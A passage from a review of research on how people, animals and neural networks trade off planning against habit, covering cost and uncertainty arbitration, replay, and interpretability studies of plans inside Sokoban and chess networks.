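They also count the cognitive control that planning uses, in addition to the time it takes. People could apply that control to other tasks, and they tend to avoid tasks that demand a lot of it unless they are paid enough. In one study they describe, people who had to hold two numbers in mind during a trial of the two-step task showed virtually no planning on that trial.

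The stakes experiments changed the benefit of planning. In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman instead changed the effort it required, by adding a step to some trials. On easy trials, people picked one of three spaceships, each of which flew to a different planet. On hard trials, they first picked a space station, which determined the spaceships on offer. The planets and their rewards were the same on both kinds of trial, and people planned less on the hard ones. However, errors can also build up more over a longer search, so the uncertainty rule also predicts less planning on hard trials.

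Kim and colleagues found that people planned more as their task became more complex, unless its transitions were also very uncertain. Complexity can increase both the benefit of planning and the effort it takes, so its effect on planning depends on which increases more.

### Replay before a choice

If people plan more when planning is more useful, their brains should show more signs of planning just before choices where it helps most. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for replay, the rapid reactivation of a sequence of places or images. They recorded the magnetic fields of participants' brains with magnetoencephalography, which can track activity by the millisecond.

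Participants learned two separate worlds, each with two starting points that led to the same two paths. Each path was a series of three pictures ending in a reward of 0 to 9 points, and the rewards drifted over time. A participant could repeat a choice that had been well rewarded if a trial began at the same starting point as the last trial in that world, but if the starting point changed, they needed to know that the new options led to the same paths. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise the brain's response to each picture, then tested whether the responses to a path's pictures reappeared in order before the choice.

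People replayed the paths in forward order, with about 70 milliseconds between pictures. This replay was stronger when the starting point had changed (regression coefficient 0.141, p = 0.0004). Replay of the paths in the other world, which had no bearing on the choice, showed no such difference. The effect appeared for both the path a person went on to choose and the path they rejected, as expected if they were considering both. People also took slightly longer to respond when the starting point had changed.

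The experiment measured whether replay rises with the usefulness of planning, but it did not vary the cost of time. It also does not show that replay produced the good choices. People chose once per trial, at the start, so they could have remembered how much reward each path gave without running through its pictures. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that replaying a path may be a default strategy.

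The timing of replay can also vary. In a related experiment by Liu and colleagues, replay linked to this kind of inference came after the reward, when people could update their other options in advance. Wimmer's participants could not predict which world would come next, so preparing early was less useful. An experimenter who looked for planning only just before an action would miss planning done earlier, after a reward.

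### Choosing how far to plan

The agent that Keramati and colleagues simulated looked at most three steps ahead and used cached values for the rest. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, tested whether people do something similar. If an agent looks $k$ steps ahead and expects rewards $r_0$ to $r_{k-1}$ along the way, it values an action as

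$$Q(s,a) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{k-1} + \gamma^{k}\, Q_{\text{habit}}(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the state it reaches after $k$ steps and $a'$ is its next action there. With $k = 0$ only the cached value remains, and the agent acts purely from habit. With a large enough $k$ the cached value hardly matters, and the agent is a pure planner.

The two-step task is too short to reveal anything in between, so the researchers added a step. People made two choices in a row, each with a common transition (70%) and a rare one (30%), and ended in one of four final states. Only one of the four held a reward, which stayed put for about five trials on average and then moved. After a rewarded trial, each depth of planning implies a different pattern of first choices:

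| Transitions on the last trial | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, then common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, then rare | Repeat | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare, then common | Repeat | Switch | Switch |
| Rare, then rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

An agent that plans one step ahead tries to return to the middle state that preceded the reward, without considering how it got from there to the final state. An agent that plans two steps ahead aims for the final state.

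One group of 15 people had 2 seconds for each response, and another group of 15 had 700 milliseconds. The best-fitting model for both groups mixed planning depths 1 and 2, with no pure habit at the first choice. Depth 1 had more weight in the group under time pressure. At the second choice, where only one step remained, the weight on habit was 0.59 under time pressure and 0.37 without it. People who relied more on the shallow plan at the first choice also tended to rely more on habit at the second, which is consistent with some people being less able or less willing to plan than others.

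The groups were small, and one of the comparisons didn't show the expected effect. After unrewarded trials, the depth-1 pattern was no stronger under time pressure (p = 0.9). The deadline also makes it unclear why people planned less deeply. Someone with 700 milliseconds may stop because another step isn't worth the time or because the time has run out. The stakes experiments are better evidence that people weigh the benefits of planning against the time and effort it takes, because people changed how much they planned without a change in deadline.

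Even under a tight deadline, people may adjust how much a habit influences them. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) reports an experiment in which people practised a sequence of actions and then had 600 milliseconds for each response. The habit's influence grew with repetition, but according to one of the models, at least half the participants adjusted that influence depending on whether the habit suited their current goal.

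The same rule can set how far ahead the agent searches. The agent looks one step further if the expected gain exceeds the reward it would forgo by taking the extra time. Suppose each step takes 0.4 seconds and the reward rate is 0.5 per second, so each step forgoes 0.2. If the first three steps are worth 1.0, 0.5 and 0.15, the agent stops after two. If the reward rate triples while the gains stay the same, each step forgoes 0.6 and the agent stops after one. A network that follows such a rule could switch from planning to habit by gradually shortening its search, and an experimenter who sorted its moves into "planned" and "habitual" would miss most of the change.

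An agent that decides one step at a time whether to keep searching can also stop too early. In a puzzle, a trap may become visible only when the agent looks four moves ahead. If the agent expects no gain from looking one move ahead, it would never search far enough to find the trap.

### Uncertainty and cost compared

The two rules agree about a rat with a single lever and about a rat with two levers that earn different but equally good foods. Their predictions differ in other cases with two levers:

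| After long training | Uncertainty rule | Cost rule |
|---|---|---|
| One lever | Habit | Habit |
| Two levers, different foods of equal value | Planning | Planning |
| Two levers, same food | Habit or planning | Planning |
| Two levers, one food clearly better | Planning | Habit |

The uncertainty rule compares how reliable two estimates of the same action's value are, so it ignores the value of the other lever. The cost rule takes both levers into account, because if one food is clearly better, the rat already knows which lever to press and gains nothing from a more exact estimate. An experimenter could test this difference by overtraining rats on two unequal levers, devaluing the better food and giving the rats an extinction test. Rats that follow the uncertainty rule should change levers at once, while rats that follow the cost rule should keep pressing the old one at first.

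Keramati and colleagues suggest another experiment, which changes only the planner's estimates. The experimenter first trains a rat moderately in a T-shaped maze with food in the right arm, towards a window. The experimenter then places the rat in that arm a few times, with food appearing at random or not at all. This makes the planner's estimates for the arm less certain but doesn't affect the habit of turning right, because the rat doesn't make the turn during these visits. Finally, the rat starts from the opposite end of the maze, where turning right leads away from the window.

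If the rat chooses between planning and habit by uncertainty, it should now rely more on habit and turn right. If it chooses by cost, it should still run towards the window, because the planner's uncertainty isn't part of that rule. The lower reward rate should also make it slightly more willing to plan. The experimenter has to keep the middle phase short, because a rat that learns the food is gone has a good reason to avoid the arm. The experiment also needs a control group to rule out a simple habit of approaching the window.

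The stakes experiments favour some form of rule that weighs the benefits of planning against the resources it uses. Multiplying all rewards by the same number multiplies the errors of both controllers equally, so a comparison of their uncertainties shouldn't change. Such a comparison could explain an effect of stakes only if the error from search stayed fixed as rewards grew, which would make the planner relatively more accurate at high stakes. But Ding's experiments supported arbitration by reliability and gave no consistent support to theories that weigh benefits against resources.

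*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) argues that the two rules may be parts of one calculation. Suppose the planner's estimates in the worked example also have errors, with a standard deviation of 6, and the agent averages them with its cached values, weighting each by its precision. The value of planning then falls from 1.24 to about 0.36, below its cost of 0.5, so the agent acts from habit. Planning is worth more when the cached values are uncertain and less when the planner's estimates are, and the agent compares the resulting value with the cost of time.

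### What thinking costs a neural network

Most neural networks carry out the same calculations for every input. A network with a fixed number of layers takes as long over an obvious move as over a difficult one, so acting from habit saves no time. Since planning adds nothing to $\tau$, under the rule the network should plan whenever planning has any chance of improving the choice.

Planning can still take up some of a network's limited connections, making them unavailable for other things. This matters mostly during training, when it could influence whether the network develops a planning mechanism at all. After training, leaving that mechanism idle for one move saves nothing. The fixed number of layers also limits how far the network can look ahead, but that limit is more a source of error than a demand on resources, because it makes long plans less accurate.

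A network that can put off acting can lose time by thinking. In some environments, it could make a harmless move and keep computing, but it would then get its reward later or incur a penalty for each move. Designers can also build in this tradeoff, as Labiosa and Hanna do by making longer plans take more of their agent's time.

If a network with fixed computation switches between planning and habit from one move to the next, saving time is an unlikely reason. Its response time can't reveal the switch either, so an experimenter has to look at its choices and internal activity.

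## Finding plans inside trained game-playing networks

The usual version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, has four boxes and four targets in an area of eight by eight squares. A program generates the levels at random, and researchers test a network on levels it wasn't trained on, so memorising boards doesn't help.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network that most of the Sokoban studies examine. It has three recurrent layers and runs through them all three times before each move. Researchers call each run a tick. The network's activity carries over from tick to tick and from move to move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. A layer updates a square's numbers mainly from the numbers for that square and its eight neighbours.

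Guez and colleagues trained the DRC by trial and error without a model of the game, and nothing in its design imitates a search algorithm. After a billion moves of training, it solved 99% of the test levels. An agent that simulated future moves with an explicit model solved 84%. On levels with seven boxes instead of four, the DRC's performance fell by only 3.5%. It also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

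Planning would explain all of this, but Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by its effects on behaviour, not by the process that produces them. A large enough collection of rules of thumb might have the same effects. To rule that out, later researchers had to look inside the network.

### Probing, watching and editing a plan

Bush and colleagues studied a DRC of their own in three steps, starting with linear probes. Some probes predict future box pushes, and others predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square. Both kinds can also predict "never". Each probe uses only the 32 numbers for its own square in one layer, so with five possible outputs it has 160 weights. Giving the probes the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares as well barely improved their predictions. The network therefore seems to store each part of its plan in the numbers for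 the square where that part will happen.

The second step was to watch plans form. When the probes' outputs are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form routes from boxes to targets. The network extends these routes forward from the box and backward from the target, working on several at once. In some levels, a direct route appears first but is blocked, so the network replaces it with a longer one. In others, the network changes which box it plans to push to which target.

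These examples are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they are also the weakest part of the case because they depend on how the researchers interpreted pictures. Bush and colleagues also made a measurement that gives some support. When they held the agent still for five moves, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over the 15 extra ticks. This shows that the plan gets closer to what the agent eventually does, but it doesn't show that the network improves the plan by predicting consequences.

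The plans also changed when the researchers added or removed walls during a level. A new wall changes which moves are possible, much like the swapped doors that a successor representation fails to handle. This test is easier, however, because the wall appears in the network's input and the network has trained on a huge variety of layouts.

The third step was to edit the plan. Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They edited the agent's activity so that the probes would output "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the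 level by the long route. As a control, they made random edits of similar size to the activity.

| Edited layer | Agent's path, probe edit | Agent's path, random edit | Box's route, probe edit | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success rate varied widely across directions, with a standard deviation above 30 percentage points for the agent's path. They may have worked because these levels offer only two routes, so any strong disturbance on the short one could send the agent down the long one. The box edits in layer 3 are the most convincing, because random edits there almost never worked.

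Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) objected that such levels are toy levels that mostly don't need long-term planning. They tested a similar box probe on difficult standard levels, where editing a box's direction redirected the agent as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box somewhere it could not usefully leave. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. The failures might mean that the network checks where a push leads, but each edit changed only one square, so it may have conflicted with the rest of the plan.

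Bush and colleagues also studied when plans emerge by saving a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. The copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately also gained more from five extra steps of computation at the start of a level, which is a behavioural sign of planning. We would expect this correlation if the plans produced the gain, but many abilities improve early in training and would show a similar correlation. Editing the plans in each saved copy would be a better test, since it would show when they began to control the agent's moves.

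### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) read plans directly from the channels of a DRC, without probes. They inspected all 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and labelled 59 as path channels. Most path channels represent a single direction. A high value on a square means that a box, or in some channels the agent, will leave that square in that direction. A route therefore appears as a trail of high values across the channels for up, down, left and right.

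Suppose a box has to go down and right, in either order, to reach its target. On the first tick, connections that respond to boxes and targets increase activity in the path channels on the squares around them. The recurrent connections then extend the routes one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. Some recurrent connections pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. These are weaker than the connections that continue straight, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

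Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which keep routes from running through them. The connections that extend a route also spread these negative values back along it. If a route leads to a dead end, its last few squares switch off first, then the ones before them, until another route can take over. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a form of backtracking.

Eventually both routes, down-then-right and right-then-down, connect the box to the target. On the box's square, the channels for "down" and "right" suppress each other, so whichever is slightly stronger soon shuts off the other. Removing the connections between these two channels left both routes active. A separate group of long-term channels, which isn't part of this competition, stores moves for later, for example when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions.

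To test their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that a group of channels had carried over from earlier moves, forcing the network to recompute those channels from a single view of the board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased explains the difference only partly. The network evidently relies on a plan that it keeps from move to move and cannot fully rebuild from a single view of the board.

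The team also edited channels to change the agent's next move. The scores for the two probes come from the 2024 paper.

| What the researchers edited | Moves redirected |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
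| Agent probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels have the highest scores but provide the least evidence of planning. They hold the move the network is about to make, and a network that acted purely from habit could have similar channels. The useful comparison is between the path channels and the probes.

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to their training. A probe is trained to predict the future move, so it gives weight to any channel that correlates with that move, even if the channel doesn't affect it. Suppose a probe weights four channels equally, but only one affects the move. An edit of total size 10 along the probe's direction raises each channel by 5, because $\sqrt{4 \times 5^2} = 10$. Applying the whole edit to the channel that affects the move would raise it by 10.

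This explanation matters mainly for the agent's path, where the score rises from 20.7% to 53.2%. The improvement for boxes is small, and the margins of error (about two percentage points on each score) overlap. The agent path channels still score much lower than the box channels because they affect the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included both kinds of moves. So when a probe predicts well but editing along it does little, the network may still have a plan that the probe mixes with irrelevant activity.

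The account also holds up beyond the original network and board size. The same kinds of connection appeared in four more networks trained from different random starts. Strengthening the route-extending connections by a factor of 1.4 allowed a network trained on 10-by-10 boards, counting the outer walls, to solve a 40-by-40 level.

### Does the DRC search?

Bush and colleagues describe the DRC's method as a parallel search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search under their definition, which requires comparing several plans. They saw it replace one plan with another, but found no evidence that it held several plans at once, had a way to choose between them, or represented how valuable each one was.

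The researchers then compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising positions first. If the DRC worked the same way, it would need more thinking steps on levels where A* has to explore more positions. They found no such correlation. This is good evidence that the DRC doesn't work like A*, but weak evidence that it doesn't search at all. A* explores one position at a time, while the DRC updates the whole board at once, so the DRC's thinking time should depend more on the length of a route than on the number of alternatives. The levels that needed more thinking steps did have longer solutions.

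The 2025 paper reports some of what the earlier study could not find. Two partial routes can be active together, and one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues now say that the network extends its routes by bidirectional search, as Bush and colleagues suggested. They also compare the path channels to a value function, because targets add positive activity and obstacles add negative activity, and both spread along a route. Their claim to have found a mesa-optimizer depends partly on this comparison.

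Unlike a true value, however, the path channels don't reflect a route's length. Each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so a longer route should have a lower value. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first and then suppresses the other. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. When two routes are equally long, small biases in the connections decide between them, such as one that favours "down" over "right".

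Choosing the first route to connect could still be a kind of search. Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, extends every route one step at a time and stops when one reaches the goal. It finds the shortest route without calculating a value for any of them. By that standard the DRC searches, at least for one box at a time. But no one has shown that it assigns values to complete plans for the whole level and compares them.

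A simple race between routes favours whichever connects first, even if taking it blocks another box, whereas comparing complete plans could favour a longer route that leaves the level solvable. The DRC solves many levels that a greedy player could not, so a race is probably not its whole method. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account of the network as partial, and the part most relevant to this dispute is how the network coordinates several boxes.

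### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a hand-coded search algorithm. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied the network alone, which still plays very well. The network processes each position in a single pass through 15 layers, so any look-ahead has to happen within that pass. Unlike the DRC, it learned to reproduce the results of searches by an earlier version of the program.

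The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the one Leela would make after the opponent's reply. For each puzzle, they prepared a slightly altered board on which the winning move was less attractive. They then copied Leela's activity for one square from the altered board into its processing of the original.

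Copying the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the largest reduction in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Removing this connection sharply reduced the odds of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than removing the 4,095 other connections in the same group. A simple probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

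These experiments followed a single line of play, so they are evidence of look-ahead but not of search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended them to the seventh move, where the signs of look-ahead were much weaker. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles, each with two first moves that are about equally good. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if the network compares lines by where they lead, so it is some of the best evidence of search in any of these networks.

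Even so, Cruz cannot rule out sophisticated pattern matching. Leela seems to process checkmates differently from other positions, and the connections that matter depend on which moves land on the same square. A network could learn many separate patterns, each covering a few moves, without learning a general procedure for working out the consequences of a move.

### When look-ahead loses

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied positions in which Leela seems to find the right move but plays a different one. They passed the activity after each layer through the network's output stage to see which move it favoured at that layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the final one.

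Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead had not failed. The third move still affected the odds of the correct first move, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The correct moves were mostly checks and captures, often as part of a sacrifice, but in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games, overrides the solution in the last few layers.

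To test this, they edited the activity near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. In a separate set of puzzles, the edited network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so the edit did more than uncover answers the network had already found. It may simply have made Leela more aggressive, which helps on puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice.

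Finding look-ahead inside a network therefore doesn't show that it will determine the network's move. Brain scans of people likewise showed signals for options that they then rejected. Leela's preference for safe moves also resembles a habit in one respect. When the researchers gave the network the positions after the correct move and after its own choice, it rated the first as better in 97.0% of the puzzles. But they did not test whether the preference would persist if the value of winning or losing a piece changed, so calling it a habit would be premature.

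### Future positions in ForageWorld

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that see only a small part of their surroundings, unlike players of Sokoban and chess, who see the whole board. In ForageWorld, a simulated grid of 96 by 96 squares, the agent sees an area of 9 by 11. It has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators, and it starts each episode in an unfamiliar arena. The agent is a recurrent network with no explicit world model. In some experiments, the researchers also trained it to report its position relative to its starting point.

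In a new arena, the agents first explored in widening loops, then later travelled mostly directly between food patches they had already found. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in a summary with the same title, report that a decoder could predict from the network's activity where the agent would be at least 50 to 100 steps later. They interpret this as a sign of implicit planning, but acknowledge that behaviour alone could not distinguish planning from a simple rule for moving towards food.

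Decoding an agent's future positions is also limited evidence that it plans. A successor representation can predict where an agent will go without working out a route, just as someone who knows a commuter's habits can predict where they will be in half an hour. Training a network to track its position may also make its future positions easier to decode. The Sokoban studies provide much stronger evidence because the agent took a different route when researchers edited the decoded plan. The equivalent test in ForageWorld would be to edit the decoded destination and check whether the agent goes somewhere else.

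A single rule, such as "go to the best patch you remember, and explore if you don't remember one", could produce what looks like a switch from exploring to revisiting. The agent's memories would change while its way of choosing stayed the same.

### Planning without a measured switch

The Sokoban experiments show that model-free training can produce a network that forms plans, revises them and acts on them. They reveal less about how the network behaved before it could plan. Early in training, the DRC might have been acting from habit, following crude rules or moving almost at random. Bush and colleagues measured how plans developed during training, but not whether they replaced an earlier way of choosing moves.

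It is also unclear whether a trained DRC ever stops relying on its plan from one move to the next. The network still solved some levels after losing the contents of its path channels, but it could have built new plans in the three ticks before each move. A failed edit doesn't show that a move was habitual, because edits can fail for other reasons. To identify a habitual move, researchers would need to find a habitual proposal alongside the planned one and show that the agent followed the habitual one.

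Leela comes closest to this, because its look-ahead and its preference for safe play sometimes favour different moves. But the theories of arbitration also predict when control should shift from one to the other, for instance when the look-ahead becomes less reliable or the stakes rise. Sandmann and colleagues changed the balance by editing the network, and did not test whether it shifts under such conditions without editing.

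## Networks that learn when to think

Leela and the DRC do a fixed amount of computation before each move. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes a network with a separate action for thinking. At each step, the network can either move, which takes 400 milliseconds, or run a rollout, which takes 120 milliseconds. An episode lasts 20 seconds, so each rollout leaves less time for moving.

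### Rollouts in a maze

The network moves around a maze of 16 squares, with new walls and a new hidden goal in every episode. Each time it reaches the goal, it earns a reward and restarts from a random square. Once it has found the goal, it can earn more by returning quickly.

In a rollout, the network samples an imaginary move from its own policy, predicts where that move would lead, then samples another from the predicted square. The rollout ends after eight imagined moves, or sooner if the network predicts that it has reached the goal. On the next step, the network receives the imagined moves and whether they reached the goal as extra input. This input changes the network's activity, and so the probabilities of its next moves, but its weights stay fixed.

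To isolate the effect of a rollout, Jensen and colleagues put the network in the same maze, square and internal state twice, once with a successful rollout and once with an unsuccessful one. The successful rollout made the network more likely to take the first move in that rollout, and the unsuccessful one made it less likely. The network was planning, because it formed a sequence of moves, predicted the result and used that prediction to guide its behaviour. The researchers had built in the rollout procedure, but the network had to learn when to use it and how to respond to it.

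After 8 million training episodes, the network ran rollouts on about 30% of its steps, which took up about 11% of its time. It ran more of them early in a trial and far from the goal. The researchers also gave the maze to 94 people, who spent longer thinking in the same situations. They adjusted their estimates of thinking time for how long each person took to respond when the screen showed the best route.

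The researchers then made the network follow each person's moves and recorded how likely it was to run a rollout in each position. This probability had a correlation of 0.186 with the person's thinking time. Part of the correlation arises because people think longer, and the network is more likely to run a rollout, when the goal is far away. Controlling for distance reduced the correlation to 0.070, which corresponds to about half a percent of the variation in thinking time. Distance alone had a correlation of 0.272 with thinking time, so it was a better predictor than the network.

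The evidence that rollouts help the network is stronger. When the researchers blocked the rollouts, the network collected fewer rewards, even though it had more time to move. It also collected fewer when they shuffled the timing of the rollouts without changing their number, so it had learned when a rollout was worth running.

In another test, the network had to run a set number of rollouts just after it first found the goal, and could run no more after that. The more rollouts it ran, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed to return to the goal. The improvement was much smaller when the network did not receive the rollouts' results, so most of it came from that information rather than the extra processing. However, 15 rollouts take 1.8 seconds, which is enough time for four moves, so the shorter route would not always justify the delay.

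### Pacing in Sokoban

The DRC has no rollout action and cannot stand still. Sometimes it walks in a circle without touching a box. Every move reduces its reward, so circling is wasteful unless the extra computation helps. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and argue that it gives the network time to improve its plan before a push it cannot undo.

The researchers found 13,702 of these circles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five moves. They then used their box probe on hard levels to measure the network's plan by its F1 score, which is high only if the probe predicts most of the later pushes and makes few false predictions. Because plans improve as a level goes on, they compared each move in a circle with a move made at the same point in another episode.

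| | Pacing | Not pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Plan score (at the start of a circle, for pacing) | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Improvement in score per move | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth in plan length per move | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The network therefore paces when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while the network is pacing. This faster improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a poor plan has more room to improve than a good one.

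Experiments that changed the network's thinking time are more convincing. The researchers gave it six thinking steps at the start of each level, during which it received the same board repeatedly and its chosen moves had no effect. This removed about 75% of the early circles and raised the success rate by 4.7%. They also replaced individual circles with an equal number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the network then took the same route as before for at least 30 moves, the median solution length. So the network mostly needed the time the circle took rather than the movement itself.

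Thinking steps help by preventing hasty pushes. On levels that the network could solve only with six thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early without them. In one such level, the network without thinking steps moved one box aside, then blocked a second while pushing a third towards its target. With thinking steps, it started with the third box and left room for the second.

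Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new networks that could wait. The penalty for moving was still 0.1, while the penalty for waiting ranged from 0.05 to 0.1. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the networks waited, but the total number of steps they spent pacing or waiting stayed about the same. We would expect this if the original network paced to gain time. However, the new networks differed in skill, solving between 60% and 70% of medium levels.

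It is less clear that the network decides to pace. A probe trained to detect whether it was in a circle scored only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. Perhaps an unfinished plan doesn't strongly favour any direction, so the network paces until the plan is ready. In a test level with two equally good routes, it took three steps along one, then came back and took the other, with no benefit. Training could still favour pacing over a premature push. The network would then think for longer when its plan was poor, without weighing the value of more information against the time it takes.

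### The benefit of thinking over training

Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much eight thinking steps improved the network's success rate at different points in training. Most of the gain appeared within the first 70 million moves, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. For the rest of the 2-billion-move training run, the gain held steady on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones.

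The decline resembles habit formation, since rats and the agent Keramati and colleagues simulated also deliberate less with practice. Jensen and colleagues' networks ran fewer rollouts as training continued. In Sokoban, the benefit of thinking declined on the easier levels, where a quick response is more likely to be good enough.

However, the benefit could also decline because the network fails less often. Without thinking steps, it failed 33% of medium levels after 500 million moves of training and 23% after 2 billion. If thinking steps turned one failure in ten into a success at both points, their benefit would drop from 3.3 to 2.3 percentage points, even if the network chose its moves the same way. The network may also have become better at pacing when it needs time, which would make forced thinking redundant. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly suggest that it learned better rules for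 when to think on medium levels.

Editing the network's plan after 2 billion moves of training also changes where it pushes boxes, which is direct evidence that it still plans. To show that the network has formed a habit, researchers would have to find moves that no longer depend on the plan and that it still makes after the outcome is devalued.

Even a real decline in planning may not produce a habit. When the maze network moves without a rollout, it still heads for the goal's location in the current maze. Because this quick response changes with the goal, it is closer to the goal-conditioned lookup described earlier than to a habit. Jensen and colleagues suggest that networks use rollouts because they lack either the capacity or the experience to choose well immediately. Their smaller networks often ran more rollouts than their larger ones, which fits this explanation.

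### Choosing between a reactive policy and a planner

The agent that Labiosa and Hanna described in July 2026 is built with two separate controllers, a reactive policy and a planner. The reactive policy picks a move immediately. The planner searches with a perfect model of the environment and can make a short, medium or long plan. A meta-policy learns from reward when to use the reactive policy, when to use the planner, and which plan length to choose.

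Each reactive move costs 1. A plan of $k$ moves earns

$$-\alpha k - k$$

where $\alpha k$ is the time spent planning and $k$ is the time spent moving. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so a plan of 15 moves costs 22.5. The reactive policy is the better choice if it can get to the same place in 22 moves or fewer.

The reactive policy consists of four networks trained to copy the planner on half of the tasks, so it often performs poorly on the other half. Its uncertainty score is high when the networks disagree or when their combined prediction does not clearly favour one move. The meta-policy's inputs, all available without a search, are this score, the distance to the goal, its own last choice, and the same information from the previous three decisions.

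| Task | Learned choice | Reactive only | Best fixed plan length | Reactive share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | -24.3 | -133.0 | -44.7 (medium) | 44.4% |
| Fetching a key and opening a door | -25.1 | -135.2 | -27.2 (medium) | 23.8% |
| Moving a robot arm around obstacles | -12.2 | -132.4 | -30.0 (long) | 77.0% |
| Grid maze | -19.3 | -56.2 | -24.5 (long) | 51.1% |
| Continuous navigation | -39.6 | -140.8 | -41.2 (short) | 20.0% |

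The first three columns of numbers show average return, where a value closer to zero means the agent finished sooner. The meta-policy beat every fixed strategy on all five tasks, though only narrowly on the key and navigation tasks. It did best with the robot arm, where it mostly used the reactive policy and planned when that policy was likely to fail.

Labiosa and Hanna then removed parts of the meta-policy's input. Without the uncertainty score, its average return fell from -24.1 to -36.8. Without the earlier decisions, it fell to -43.5, perhaps because the agent could no longer tell whether it was making progress. Uncertainty therefore helped the agent choose when to plan, but the earlier decisions helped more. The experiment only partly tests the theory that the brain compares two uncertainties, because the planner's model was perfect and the meta-policy received no estimate of the planner's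 error.

When the penalty for planning rose, the agent planned less often, as the cost rule predicts. But it kept using short, medium and long plans in about the same proportions, so it had learned when to plan but not to shorten its plans to save time. Adding a small amount of noise to its actions did change the length of its plans. Long plans fell from about 20% of its choices to 5%, and reactive moves rose from about 45% to 70%. The agent carries out each plan to the end without checking it, so errors build up more over a long plan.

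In the experiment closest to habit formation, the reactive policy kept learning by copying the planner's moves. On the three tasks the researchers tested, the policy's uncertainty fell during training and the agent eventually stopped planning altogether, which is a measured switch from planning to quick responses. The policy copied actions without regard to reward, much as habits form in the repetition account of Miller and colleagues.

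Labiosa and Hanna did not test what happens when an outcome loses its value. Their uncertainty score might not help here, because it measures how unfamiliar a situation is to the reactive policy. If the goal became worthless but looked the same, the score would stay low and the agent would probably keep heading for it. A visible change might raise the score and prompt the agent to plan again.

### When reward favours a thought

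A network with no planner can also learn to take actions that affect only its own internal state. Hanna and Corrado call these thought actions in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025). A thought action earns no reward, but it moves the agent into a different "thought state", in which it may act differently.

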